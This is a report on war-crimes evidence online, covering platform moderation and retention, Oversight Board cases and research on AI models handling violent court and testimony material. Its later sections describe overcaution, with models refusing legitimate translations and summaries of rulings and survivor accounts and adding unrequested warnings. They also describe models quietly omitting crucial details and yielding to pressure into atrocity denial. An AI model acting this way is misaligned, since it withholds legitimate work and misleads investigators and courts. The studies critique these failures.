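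A court needs to know where a recording came from, when and where someone made it, and whether anyone has changed it since. The Berkeley Protocol sets standards for answering these questions in investigations that use online material. According to New Lines Magazine's *Preserving the Ephemera of War*, it calls for a clear online source, intact metadata (information stored with a file, such as the time and place of recording) and, where possible, a confirmed location.

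Facebook and Twitter automatically strip metadata from uploaded pictures and videos, as the BBC's *Are tech companies removing evidence of war crimes?* (2022) explains. Investigators then have to work out the location by other means, such as comparing buildings and craters with satellite images. Telegram leaves the metadata in place and removes little, so it became one of Human Rights Watch's best sources on Ukraine.

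Lawyers call the record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence its chain of custody. If a video passes from a witness to a friend, then to a website and an investigator, a defence lawyer can ask what happened to it at each step. Wendy Betts directs eyeWitness, an International Bar Association project whose app preserves this record from the moment of filming. She told the BBC that any gap in the record makes footage more suspect, because someone could have altered it in that time. A copy kept by the platform has an advantage over a stranger's repost, since the company can confirm which account uploaded it and when.

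In 2017, the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued a warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relying partly on social media videos that appeared to show his involvement in the unlawful killing of 33 people. Investigators distinguish evidence that a crime took place from evidence that connects a suspect to it, and the videos helped with both. Alexa Koenig of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in Just Security's *Meta’s Oversight Board Recommends Major Advance in International Accountability* (2023) that prosecutors had other information too, but would have had no case without the posts. However, a warrant requires less proof than a conviction, and the videos were never challenged at trial because gunmen killed al-Werfalli in 2021.

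A Swedish court sentenced Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former Syrian rebel, to life in prison. He had appeared in a video of a militia executing bound prisoners in 2012, and he claimed that they had been sentenced to death after a lengthy trial. The prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, found YouTube videos of Sakhanh in the battle that preceded the killings and got the exact posting times from the company. He also obtained data from the militia's deleted Facebook account, including a time-stamped announcement of its attack. The Intercept reported that this timeline left at most 48 hours between the announcement and the execution, too little for the trial Sakhanh described.

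### Showing, hiding and preserving

The public could no longer see the militia's account, but Facebook still had the data. Debates about war footage often treat removal as if it settled both matters at once. Whether to show a post and whether to keep a copy are separate decisions, with four possible results:

| | The company keeps a copy | The company keeps no copy |
|---|---|---|
| The public can see the post | The evidence survives even if the user later deletes the post | The evidence lasts only as long as the post does |
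| The public cannot see the post | A court may still obtain it, as in Sakhanh's case | The evidence survives only if someone else copied it, as Mnemonic did in Imad's case |

Attorps told The Intercept that the removal of violent videos worried him as a prosecutor but left him "a bit relieved" as a citizen. The two views are consistent, because hiding a video without destroying it is enough to protect viewers from shock, deny extremists an audience and spare a prisoner humiliation.

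Videos that platforms leave up can also be lost. In 2023 Elon Musk announced that X would delete accounts that had been inactive for several years, including many that Airwars and other groups relied on for documentation.

A company can also limit a post without hiding it completely, by putting up a warning screen, blurring an image until the viewer chooses to see it, or keeping the post available only to people who have its exact address. The Oversight Board has mostly relied on the warning screen, beginning with a video from Sudan.

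### A victim of the coup in Sudan

On 25 October 2021 Sudan's army overthrew the civilian leadership and cut off the internet. The next day a Facebook user posted a video of a person lying beside a car with a severe head wound and a detached eye. Voices in the background said someone had beaten the victim and left them in the street. The caption urged people to stand together and not to trust the military, with hashtags about documenting its abuses.

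Meta's software flagged the post, and a reviewer removed it under the Violent and Graphic Content standard. Meta also barred the user from posting for 30 days, during a crackdown on protesters and journalists. The user appealed, and on 29 October Meta's policy staff granted a newsworthiness allowance. But they communicated the decision outside the usual system, and Meta did not restore the post until 2 December. Meta told the Board that such videos can warn people nearby of danger, particularly during an internet blackout. By that reasoning, the post had lost most of its practical value by the time Meta restored it.

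In *Sudan graphic video* (2022), the Oversight Board agreed that the post should be available behind a warning screen that excluded minors. It acknowledged that the victim was identifiable and that the family might not have wanted strangers to see the footage. But it gave more weight to exposing state violence in a country where the army had taken over the state media, and considered the screen adequate protection for the victim's dignity.

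The reviewer had applied the rule correctly. The introduction to Meta's standard said people could share graphic content to raise awareness of human rights abuses. But the rule banned every video of dismemberment outside a medical setting, and the reviewers' internal guidance contained no exception. A user who read the introduction would have expected the video to stay up.

Meta relied on the newsworthiness allowance to fill this gap. In the year to 8 March 2022, it granted 17 allowances for graphic content worldwide, including this one. In the first three quarters of 2021, it removed 90.7 million items under the same standard. The periods differ, and many of those items presumably had no public value, but the Board found it implausible that only 17 deserved to stay up. The Board asked Meta to add an exception to the standard for videos that document abuses, so that ordinary reviewers could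 apply it.

Meta reviewed its policy on such videos in 2023. When war broke out in Sudan that year, it also removed some graphic posts without adding strikes, to avoid penalizing people trying to raise awareness. Users avoid the 30-day ban this way, but the footage still comes down. Meta's removal of the Al-Shifa video that November showed that the rules still had a gap for some injuries.

### The Armenian prisoners

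The victim in Sudan was apparently a civilian whom the army's opponents wanted the world to see. Footage of prisoners of war is harder to judge because Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention requires the state that holds them to protect them from "insults and public curiosity". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose commentary is a leading guide to the convention, explains that exposing prisoners to public curiosity is humiliating even when no one insults them, and that the ban covers the internet.

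The ICRC allows someone to reveal a prisoner's identity only if a compelling public interest or the prisoner's own vital interest justifies it. Images of abuse can also serve as evidence of war crimes, so its commentary calls for a reasonable balance between their value and the harm they may do.

In May 2022, Meta added its own rule banning posts that reveal a prisoner of war's name, identification number or face, even if the user is condemning the captors' behavior. Ordinary reviewers cannot enforce the rule by themselves and must pass the post to a specialist team, because someone has to establish that the person is a captured soldier.

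In October 2022 a Facebook page that documented alleged Azerbaijani war crimes posted a video of soldiers pulling men from rubble. According to the Oversight Board's *Armenian prisoners of war video* (2023), black squares cover the faces of the men who appear to be Azerbaijani soldiers, while the faces of the Armenians are visible. Some of the Armenians appear injured and others dead. At the end an unseen person, possibly the one filming, curses at a wounded prisoner and orders him to stand. The caption accused Azerbaijani soldiers of torturing prisoners and mentioned the European Union's recent gas deal with Azerbaijan.

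Meta's security team saw the video on Twitter while monitoring the conflict and then found a copy in a Facebook post that no user had reported. Specialists agreed that the post broke the rule on prisoners but granted a newsworthiness allowance within two days and added a warning screen. They also entered the video in a matching bank that was supposed to put the same screen on other copies. That step failed, and Meta completed it by hand about a month later.

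#### Why the video stayed up

The Board upheld Meta's decision and endorsed the general ban on identifying prisoners, but thought that several facts justified an exception:

- The video documented apparent violations of the law of war, and the user was trying to expose them, even if the captors had made the recording.
- It showed that some of the men had been alive when captured, and in what condition.
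- Meta had no evidence that videos like this were making things worse for prisoners in this conflict, but did find that international organizations were using them to put pressure on Azerbaijan.
- Similar material was available mainly on social media and was relevant to legal proceedings.

The Board also recalled the photographs of detainees at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, which led to public condemnation and prosecutions in 2004. A complete ban on images of prisoners would be a mistake, because a state that tortures prisoners could invoke their dignity to suppress evidence of the torture.

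The third point is weaker than it looks. Meta acknowledged that relatives of identified prisoners can face suspicion, ostracism or violence. This would happen in villages and barracks, where a company monitoring social media would rarely detect it, so the absence of evidence doesn't prove that the video was harmless. The user's good intentions don't remove the risk either, since a hostile neighbour can recognize a face regardless of the caption.

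Meta told the Board that prisoners whose captors record them criticizing their own army may face greater danger on returning home than prisoners shown suffering abuse. A staged confession also serves as propaganda for the captors, whereas a video of abuse incriminates them. The Board reached the opposite result for the Rapid Support Forces' video of a captive in Sudan, where the user sided with the captors in the caption.

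#### What the warning screen could not do

The warning screen made it less likely that a prisoner's mother would come across the video without warning. The Board approved the screen because the footage showed dead and injured people at close range, unlike the photograph from Bucha, which showed a body at a distance. But the screen protected the prisoners less than it protected viewers and relatives, because anyone who clicked through could still identify them.

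Blurring the prisoners' faces would have protected them more. YouTube has offered users a face-blurring tool since 2012, when it developed one with the human rights group Witness. The original could remain in storage for prosecutors, who need it more than the public does. Blurring wouldn't suit every case, because families search such videos for missing sons, and visible faces can prove that a prisoner was alive in enemy hands. But a blurred version is usually enough when a user mainly wants to expose abuse.

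The page had fewer than 1,000 followers and the post had fewer than 100 views, so this copy cannot have added much to the pressure on Azerbaijan or to the prisoners' exposure. Most of the pressure must have come from the video's circulation elsewhere. The copy was probably valuable mainly as a record, which Meta could have kept whether or not it removed the post.

The Board asked for clearer guidance on when to make such exceptions. Meta told the Board that it had previously made them for posts about the capture of senior commanders, prisoners reported missing and possible human rights abuses. In its human rights report for 2024, Meta (2025) said that both sides in Sudan were increasingly revealing prisoners' identities. It said it had given reviewers guidance on such posts that also accounted for the public interest in exposing abuse and finding missing prisoners.

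### Who should keep the evidence

Human Rights Watch wants an independent archive that would receive removed material from the platforms, sort it, and decide which investigators and researchers may see it. Researchers at Berkeley have proposed similar "digital lockers". Both ideas address the problem that investigators cannot ask for a video they don't know existed. TikTok removed 80 million videos in three months of 2021, 94.2 percent of them before anyone had watched them. Probably few had anything to do with war crimes, but no outsider could search for the ones that did.

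Investigators who do know what to ask for may still lack the power to get it. Police can usually use a warrant in their own country. European prosecutors who want data from an American company often have to go through treaties between governments, which can take years. International investigators have no police powers. The Intercept reported in 2017 that a 2002 US law passed to shield American soldiers from the ICC also prevented US companies from giving the court evidence.

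Keeping everything raises serious objections. The injured and the dead did not agree to appear in a permanent collection. Uploaders may delete a video because it endangers them, and YouTube told The Intercept that it has to respect the original poster's wishes even when a human rights group identifies the video as possible evidence of a killing. Longer retention also gives governments more time to demand the data, including those whose opponents did the filming. An archive would need rules on security, access and which conflicts to cover. Koenig, who supports the idea, wrote in 2023 that a shared international archive was probably still years away.

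These objections are stronger against an archive that many people can search than against a sealed copy that a company releases only for a specified investigation and deletes after a fixed period. Companies already hold data temporarily, but Koenig notes that the usual 90 days is too short for war crimes cases, which can take years or decades to build.

#### What Meta agreed to preserve

The Oversight Board first asked Meta to preserve evidence of grave crimes in May 2021, in its decision on Donald Trump's suspension. A year later, in the Sudan case, it complained that Meta had reported no progress. In the Armenian case, it asked Meta to create and publish a protocol setting out when preservation starts and ends, who can request it, how Meta shares the data and how it protects users' privacy.

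Meta's *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (2023) accepted the first request in part. Meta said it was completing a way to keep atrocity-related material beyond its normal retention period, and that it had already made extensive disclosures to the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. Citing legal and privacy concerns, it offered to brief the Board confidentially and said it would look for ways to tell the public more. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) listed the work among the effects of its recommendations.

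On 22 August 2024, Meta announced in the *H1 2024 Bi-Annual Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2024) that the new approach was complete. The following month, Meta called the work "largely completed" in its human rights report and gave the fullest public description of it. International courts and UN-authorized bodies, such as commissions of inquiry, can ask Meta to retain data for an extended period if it is relevant to their current investigations. Meta reviews each request against its policies and the law.

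This is better than deletion after the normal period, but someone has to make a request before the data disappears, so it does not save footage that nobody knows to ask for. The Board also asked Meta to hand the material over, which Meta has not promised to do. The arrangement does not extend to journalists, human rights groups or asylum seekers, and Imad could not have used it.

Meta could reduce the first problem by keeping a sealed copy of everything it removes as graphic from a war designated under its Crisis Policy Protocol. This would give investigators time to discover what they need. Meta would also be storing a lot of irrelevant and painful material, so the rule would need a firm deletion date and strict limits on access.

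#### Where this stands in 2026

Meta said in 2024 that it expected to give further updates in its annual human rights reports, but it does not mention evidence retention in the latest one, published in August 2026 (Meta, 2026). The public therefore does not know how many requests investigators have made, how many Meta has granted or how much footage it has kept.

According to the same report, Meta has generally required much higher confidence since January 2025 before its software removes a post, and it waits for users to complain about less severe violations. Ordinary graphic footage may therefore stay up more often. But Meta still searches automatically for terrorist content, so an activist's copy of an armed group's execution video remains at risk, as it was on YouTube in 2017. User complaints can also lead to the removal of evidence without software, as in Abdulsalam's case.

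YouTube told the BBC in 2023 that it is not an archive and that people who document abuses should preserve their own material. Much of that work has fallen to small organizations. The Syrian Archive had six staff and a budget of $96,000 in 2017. By 2024 its collection had grown to more than 15 million records, and Mnemonic's team for Gaza was adding over 25,000 a day. Its software collects and tags the records, but analysts still do most of the verification frame by frame, and many of them come from the country whose war they are watching.

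## AI refusals of court evidence and of requests to break the laws of war

An AI model could translate and summarize much of the material that Mnemonic's analysts now go through by hand, including witness testimony. But a survivor's account of torture contains many of the same words as a request for help with torture, so the model can wrongly refuse to process it. A refusal does less damage than deleting footage, because the investigator still has the evidence, but the evidence may go unread.

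Researchers have mostly studied AI refusals of court evidence separately from refusals of requests to break the laws of war. A refusal counts as a failure in studies of court documents but as a success in the main study of international humanitarian law. A model that refused everything would come last in the court tests and first in the humanitarian law test, so neither score means much alone.

### Translating rulings for the Swiss Supreme Court

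Clerks and judges at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use small AI models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Rulings on violent and sexual crimes often trigger the models' safeguards. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of 5,200 prompts, built from the court's public rulings, to measure how often this happens.

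The researchers searched more than 15,000 criminal-law documents for obscene, sexual and violent words, which gave them 648 long passages. AI models compared these in pairs for severity, and the researchers kept the 100 most severe. Of these, 89 concern sexual offences or minors and 11 concern physical violence. The originals were in German or French, so the researchers used a model to translate each passage into the remaining languages among German, French, Italian and English. They had to pick a model with weak safeguards because most mainstream models refused to translate some of the passages.

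Each prompt asks for a translation or a summary. The researchers varied the languages of the instruction and the output, and ran every prompt three times on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They then used a majority vote of three other AI models to classify whether each response was a refusal and whether it added a warning about the content.

| Model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Summaries with a warning | Translations with a warning |
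|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss public project) | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are for the worst passages in the court's records, so refusals should be much rarer in the court's daily work. Qwen's results show that a model of this size can do the job without refusing or commenting.

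Rates of refusals and warnings varied widely with the output language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German. GPT-OSS refused least often in English (4.4%) and most often in Italian (9.0%). Gemma added a warning to 41.2% of its translations into English, about twice its rate in the other languages. Since no language was the worst for every model, the researchers attribute the differences to uneven safety training. Results also varied by chance. Of the prompts that led to a refusal or a warning at least once, more did so in only one of the three runs than in all three, so two clerks who submit the same passage can get different results.

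### What a warning does to a translation

Wuhrmann and colleagues found that Gemma almost never refused, but they also counted remarks it added to its answers. In one example, it calls the abuse of a child "horrific" before summarizing the ruling, then ends with a note to readers about the disturbing topic. Neither remark comes from the court. The researchers argue that such additions distract court staff, who may also see them as attempts to influence their judgment of the case.

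The court's staff know the official languages and can see what the model has added, but an investigator who cannot read the original cannot tell whether the witness or the model called an attack horrific. The word also implies that the attack happened as described, even when nobody has tested the testimony yet.

A model can do more harm by leaving out details than by refusing, because an investigator who gets a refusal knows to find another translator, while a smooth summary gives no sign that anything is missing. When the researchers inspected Llama's summaries, they found that it sometimes omitted crucial details of the offence. One AI judge marked about 12% of the summaries as softened, but the judges disagreed too often about this for the figure to be reliable. In a war crimes case, an omitted detail may decide whether there was a crime at all. "They tied his hands and shot him" describes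 the killing of a prisoner, whereas "he was killed during the fighting" could describe a lawful attack.

Police work carries a similar risk. According to *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), a model's safeguards may strip offensive language from a witness statement, and its style may hide the witness's emotions. If the witness then says something markedly different in court, the defence can use the discrepancy to attack their credibility.

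### Telling the model that a court is asking

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) reports that some small models are more likely to refuse a graphic text when told that it came from a court. A human translator would probably worry less about the text after learning this. Guides to using AI often advise people to state their role, but doing so could lead to more refusals from these models.

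They gave four models 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, on topics such as violence, sex and crime. They then repeated the prompts with an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be legal counsel for a national supreme court. In a second test, they asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss judgments, with and without that sentence. The table gives the refusal rates with and without it.

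| Model | Harmless prompts, French | Harmless prompts, German | Court paragraphs, French | Court paragraphs, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% → 46.9% | 16.5% → 53.3% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 25.6% → 28.5% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4% → 25.1% | 1.9% → 3.5% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.8% → 2.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.3% → 12.7% | 4.0% → 7.4% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% → 0.2% | 0% → 0.3% | 0% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

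The largest increase was in English, where Llama's refusal rate for court paragraphs rose from 18.8% to 69.0%. The claim had a strong effect on Apertus in French but almost none in German, where the researchers checked its answers by hand for missed refusals. It affected Gemma's responses to the harmless prompts but not to the real judgments, so the effect depends on the task as well as the model.

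Kucherenko and colleagues do not know why this happens. They suggest that harmless requests on these topics already resemble what the models have learned to refuse, and that adding the claim is enough to make the models refuse some of them. The models may also have learned to distrust claims of authority, which anyone can make. Kucherenko and colleagues cite a similar finding by Campbell and colleagues in cybersecurity, where stating that the user had authorization increased refusals.

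The Swiss benchmark had the opposite result. When Wuhrmann and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B in one sentence that it was an assistant at the Swiss Supreme Court, its refusal rate halved. This model is almost nine times the size of the Llama in the other study, and it received the context as a system instruction rather than as a claim by the user. Either difference could explain the result, and Wuhrmann and colleagues want a larger test to confirm it. Until then, an institution can't assume that honest context will reduce refusals, and has to test its own model in the languages it uses.

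### Witnesses and survivors

Kucherenko and colleagues expect human rights review to face the same problem as the courts. The comparison is reasonable because both involve detailed accounts of extreme violence, and investigators who must protect witnesses also have reason to keep files off commercial services. But most of the Swiss passages concern sexual offences, and a court's summary of the facts reads differently from a survivor's own words. All the models in both studies were small enough to run locally, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about the much larger models that leading companies offer.

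In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used material closer to survivors' testimony: interviews with 21 Black men in the Washington area who had survived gun violence. They asked two small Llama models to list the themes in each excerpt. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests, mostly on the grounds that the descriptions of violence were too graphic. In some replies, the models declined to discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence", although the speakers were victims of violence. The models almost always refused excerpts containing racial slurs, even when the speaker meant no insult.

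The best runs still found every main theme that human readers had identified, because the men returned to the same subjects many times. War crimes investigators could not rely on such repetition, because they may need the one passage in which a witness names a commander or describes a killing. The most violent passages were the most likely to be left out, and for some of the men, the models left out up to 65% of what they had said.

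Larger commercial models can evidently handle some work of this kind. *The Shape of Testimony* (2026) used OpenAI's models throughout its comparison of oral history archives and checked samples by hand. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) describes growing interest in using models to extract events from reports of political violence, and concern that systematic distortions could undermine human rights documentation.

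A model that answers instead of refusing can distort the facts of a conflict. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI on 90 conversations about armed conflicts. Failures included treating unequal atrocities as equivalent and denying a genocide, and failure rates ranged from 6% to 47% across configurations. When users pressed for "balance" on crimes for which international courts had already assigned responsibility, five of the nine failed at least 80% of the time. An investigator could be worse off with a summary containing such errors than with a refusal.

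### Journalism about Gaza and advice for refugees

AI assistants may also refuse to summarize published reporting on a war. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, reports asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarize two public documents on AI in the Gaza war. One was a +972 Magazine article about Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to identify people as targets, and the other was a think tank's report. Copilot declined, citing blocked content, and declined again when El Touny repeated the request before publication. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok provided summaries.

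This is one user's experience with two documents, so it can't show how often Copilot refuses such requests. El Touny suspects a deliberate restriction on a sensitive subject, but a filter for violent content could have produced the same message. A warning about graphic material would have protected readers without withholding the reporting.

Filters can also misjudge advice to people who have fled a war. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested three filters on answers that three models gave to 30 asylum scenarios in English and Farsi. In one scenario, the authorities in Croatia had told an asylum seeker to unlock their phone. A filter marked an answer as harmful because it discussed ways to protect private data, even though the answer also mentioned getting legal advice. When another filter's policy was switched between English and Farsi, its scores for the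 same answers changed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model had written the answer.

An answer that no filter blocks may still be dangerous to follow. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 400 requests for help based on conditions described in human rights reports. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest for understanding people's situations, at 4.41 out of 5, but only 3.08 for the safety of its advice, and no other model scored higher on safety.

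### Requests to break the laws of war

Some requests about war deserve a refusal. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 prompts seeking help to violate 161 rules of customary international humanitarian law, which binds all parties through established practice, whether or not they have signed a treaty. The rules come from a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The prompts include requests for ways to terrorize a population or force medical staff to fight. Eight models from late 2024 and early 2025 received each prompt once, without follow-up.

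The researchers also counted how often a model refused and explained why, for example by mentioning the law or the harm involved. They then repeated the test with a safety instruction that set out what humanitarian and human rights law prohibit and require. The instruction also told the model to say, where relevant, that an action was illegal.

| Model | Refused | Refused with an explanation | Refused with an explanation, after the safety instruction |
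|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 24.5% | 98.5% |
| ChatGPT o3-mini | 99.1% | 7.8% | 32.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 98.8% | 36.0% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.8% | 80.1% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.0% | 56.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.5% | 74.1% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 35.4% | 58.7% |
| Mistral Large | 88.8% | 70.5% | 93.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every prompt, while Mistral Large failed to refuse 36 of them. The instruction seems to have made Mistral stricter as well as clearer. With it, Mistral refused and explained why on 93.2% of the prompts, which is more than it had previously refused with or without an explanation. The instruction had much less effect on o3-mini, which kept giving short apologies.

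Some of these refusals answer the question. One prompt asks whether "we" can flog prisoners as a deterrent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that this was not permitted and cited the UN Convention against Torture. The study counts the reply as a refusal with an explanation, but it is also a correct answer. o3-mini said only that it couldn't help, so a prison guard who didn't know the law would not have learned it. The explanation scores therefore partly measure whether a model tells people what the law says, which arguably makes them more useful than the refusal rate.

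Newer models seem to explain their refusals more often. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared how models respond to harmful requests in general. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave any reason in only 8%.

The prompts were plain and openly unlawful, so the high refusal rates cover only the easiest cases. Mavi and colleagues found the models less reliable on more complex requests. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes their study as one of the few published papers to test models explicitly against international humanitarian law, but notes that real conflicts involve grey zones as well as clear prohibitions. A model that refuses to help starve a city may still give bad advice on whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians.

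### Lawful questions about war

A good model should also be able to explain what the laws of war allow soldiers to do. Mavi and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every unlawful prompt but answered only 65.5% of harmless ones. With the safety instruction, it answered 94.4% of them. In an earlier benchmark, OR-Bench, a general instruction to be safe made models refuse more harmless requests. Mavi and colleagues attribute their better result to an instruction about specific legal violations, which suggests that clear rules can make a model more helpful and more careful at once.

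*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on lawful conduct more broadly, with 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military rules. One question describes an attack on an important target that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only with precautions, and only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Outright refusals were rare, but some smaller models declined to answer questions containing ordinary military terms such as "engage" or "hostile intent". Even strong models were less accurate on the treatment of detainees. The researchers had screened the questions by hand to avoid violence, so real requests from soldiers or lawyers might lead to more refusals.

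### Newer models

Several tests from the second half of 2026 include models from the leading companies. They show how much wrongful refusal still varies, though they do not use accounts of atrocities.

The refusal rate can be very low in ordinary conversation. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 health conversations, and only two models refused any. Claude Opus 5 declined ten, some of them from clinicians asking about patient care, and Claude Fable 5 declined three.

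A filter for one dangerous subject can greatly raise a model's refusal rate. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict what will happen in simulated environments, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each refused about 41% of the items, almost always because of restrictions on cyber content. If a company applied an equally broad filter to torture or executions, its model could become useless for war crimes work while still performing well in most other conversations.

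Newer models do not always refuse less. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) left Opus 5.5 out of its analysis because the model refused so many questions about gambles, although its predecessor, Opus 5, had refused none. On one task, Opus 5.5's refusal rate was 1% or 89% depending on the order of the options, and the safety filter returned no explanation.

The most informative tests measure refusals of both harmful requests and matching legitimate ones. *TenetBench* (2026) pairs each of 279 requests in Russian that would breach a professional code of ethics with a legitimate request based on the same scenario. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the unethical requests and only seven of the legitimate ones. No model refused more than eight legitimate requests, though stricter models tended to refuse slightly more of them. A similar test for war could pair a request to translate a survivor's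 account of a beating with a request to plan a beating.

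## Fabricated footage and state propaganda: the Haifa video and chatbot answers on Ukraine

People who collect footage of war crimes or follow a war on social media now have to rule out that AI made what they see. On 15 June 2025, two days into a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that called itself a news source posted a video of wrecked buildings and columns of smoke. An AI tool had produced the destruction, but the text over the picture read "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". Iranian missiles really were falling on Haifa, a port in northern Israel, at around that time.

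### How the video escaped a label

A person in the Philippines posted the video to a page with 161,000 followers, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). The caption was a jumble of phrases about missiles, wildfires and world leaders. The post received more than 700,000 views, although white birds flew unrealistically through the scene and several commenters wrote that AI had made the video. The news agency Agence France-Presse identified a very similar video from TikTok as AI-generated.

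Meta missed several chances to act. Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but Meta's software never sent it to a reviewer. A misinformation classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers that day, but they never rated it, because Meta sends them more than they can check. A "false" rating would have reduced the post's reach. Meta applies one post's rating to another only if the two are nearly identical, and the added text may have made this video too different from the one Agence France-Presse had checked.

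Meta has three labels for manipulated media. "AI Info" marks AI-made content, but Meta can apply it automatically only to still images. For video and audio, it relies mainly on users to disclose that they used AI. "High Risk" is for digitally created or altered content that is particularly likely to deceive the public about an important matter, and "High Risk AI" is for content of this kind that shows reliable signs of AI. Only Meta's policy staff can apply the two high-risk labels, and only after someone escalates the post. A deceptive video could therefore circulate without a label if the user who posted it didn't disclose the use of AI and nobody escalated it.

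When the Board took the case in November 2025, Meta said in *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) that the post did not break its misinformation rules. Its policy staff had not examined the video before then, and they decided too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

### Why the Board chose a label

Meta removes misinformation if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. The Board agreed that the Haifa video did not meet this standard. The video exaggerated the damage and probably distressed people, but it was unlikely to make Israeli civilians attack anyone or to change their government's response. However, the Board objected that Meta had not assessed the risk itself and had relied on the absence of flags from its local partner organizations. Many of those partners were telling the Board that Meta had become less responsive to them.

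Under the three-part test, the Board does not accept that speech can be restricted solely to keep people from being misled. It ordered a "High Risk AI" label because the page posed as a news outlet during a war, when civilians most needed accurate information, and a label was much less intrusive than removal. Meta had already moved manipulated media from the misinformation it removes to the content it labels in July 2024, according to Loyola University Chicago's comparison of policy versions.

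This remedy is limited because Meta's high-risk labels do not reduce a post's reach. Users who try to share a labeled post may see a pop-up, but Meta can still recommend it to strangers. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to demote such posts or stop recommending them, as well as label them. In the hospital and hostage cases from 2023, the Board had opposed keeping videos out of recommendations, but those videos were real and the users who posted them were raising awareness. Limiting reach does much less harm when the footage is fake and the page is misrepresenting itself, so the members who wanted demotion have the better argument here.

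The order came too late to affect the post. When the Board asked who ran the page, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts for misrepresenting identity, belonging to the owner of a disabled account, and inflating engagement. This removed both the page and the video. The page had also been eligible for Stars, a program that lets creators earn money. Enforcing the rules on fake accounts achieved more than enforcing those on misinformation, and it did not require Meta to decide what was true about the war. The Board thought Meta should have noticed the signs itself, especially since it had activated its Crisis Policy Protocol.

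### Provenance and Meta's reply

Much of the ruling concerns provenance, meaning where a file came from and how people have changed it. Under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an AI tool attaches metadata called Content Credentials to each file it makes. A platform can read the credentials and show viewers a label. An invisible watermark is part of the image or sound itself, so it can survive when someone removes the metadata. For files with neither, a platform needs a classifier that looks for other traces of AI, and classifiers make mistakes.

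None of these methods is enough on its own. Some AI tools attach no metadata, and users can easily strip metadata from a file before posting it. Meta sits on the C2PA's steering committee, yet the Board cites a study that found only some of the images and videos from Meta's own AI tools carried credentials and received proper labels.

Meta replied to the Board's seven recommendations on 8 May 2026. The table is based on Board co-chair Mansour's account in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

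| What the Board recommended | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| A separate Community Standard for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Finding dangerous misinformation in a crisis without depending on outside partners | Existing practice, according to Meta |
| Content Credentials that users can see | Partly implemented |
| Better tools for detecting AI-made images, audio and video | Partly implemented |
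| Provenance data and invisible watermarks on content from Meta's AI tools | Partly implemented |
| Much more frequent use of the high-risk labels | Assessing feasibility |
| Published penalties for users who do not disclose AI content | Assessing feasibility |

Meta has not committed to applying high-risk labels more often, the change that would have made the most difference to the Haifa video. Mansour notes that a few earlier recommendations stayed under assessment for more than two years. In response to the second recommendation, Meta pointed to lists of harmful claims that its experts review before critical events. Such lists can help with an election but are much less useful when a war begins by surprise.

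Labels also have to deal with people dismissing real footage as fake. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Investigators later confirmed that it was real, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026). The paper also describes Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in Gaza who was raising money online for his family. Accounts on Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because of garbled English embroidered on his blanket, and he spent hours arguing that he was real.

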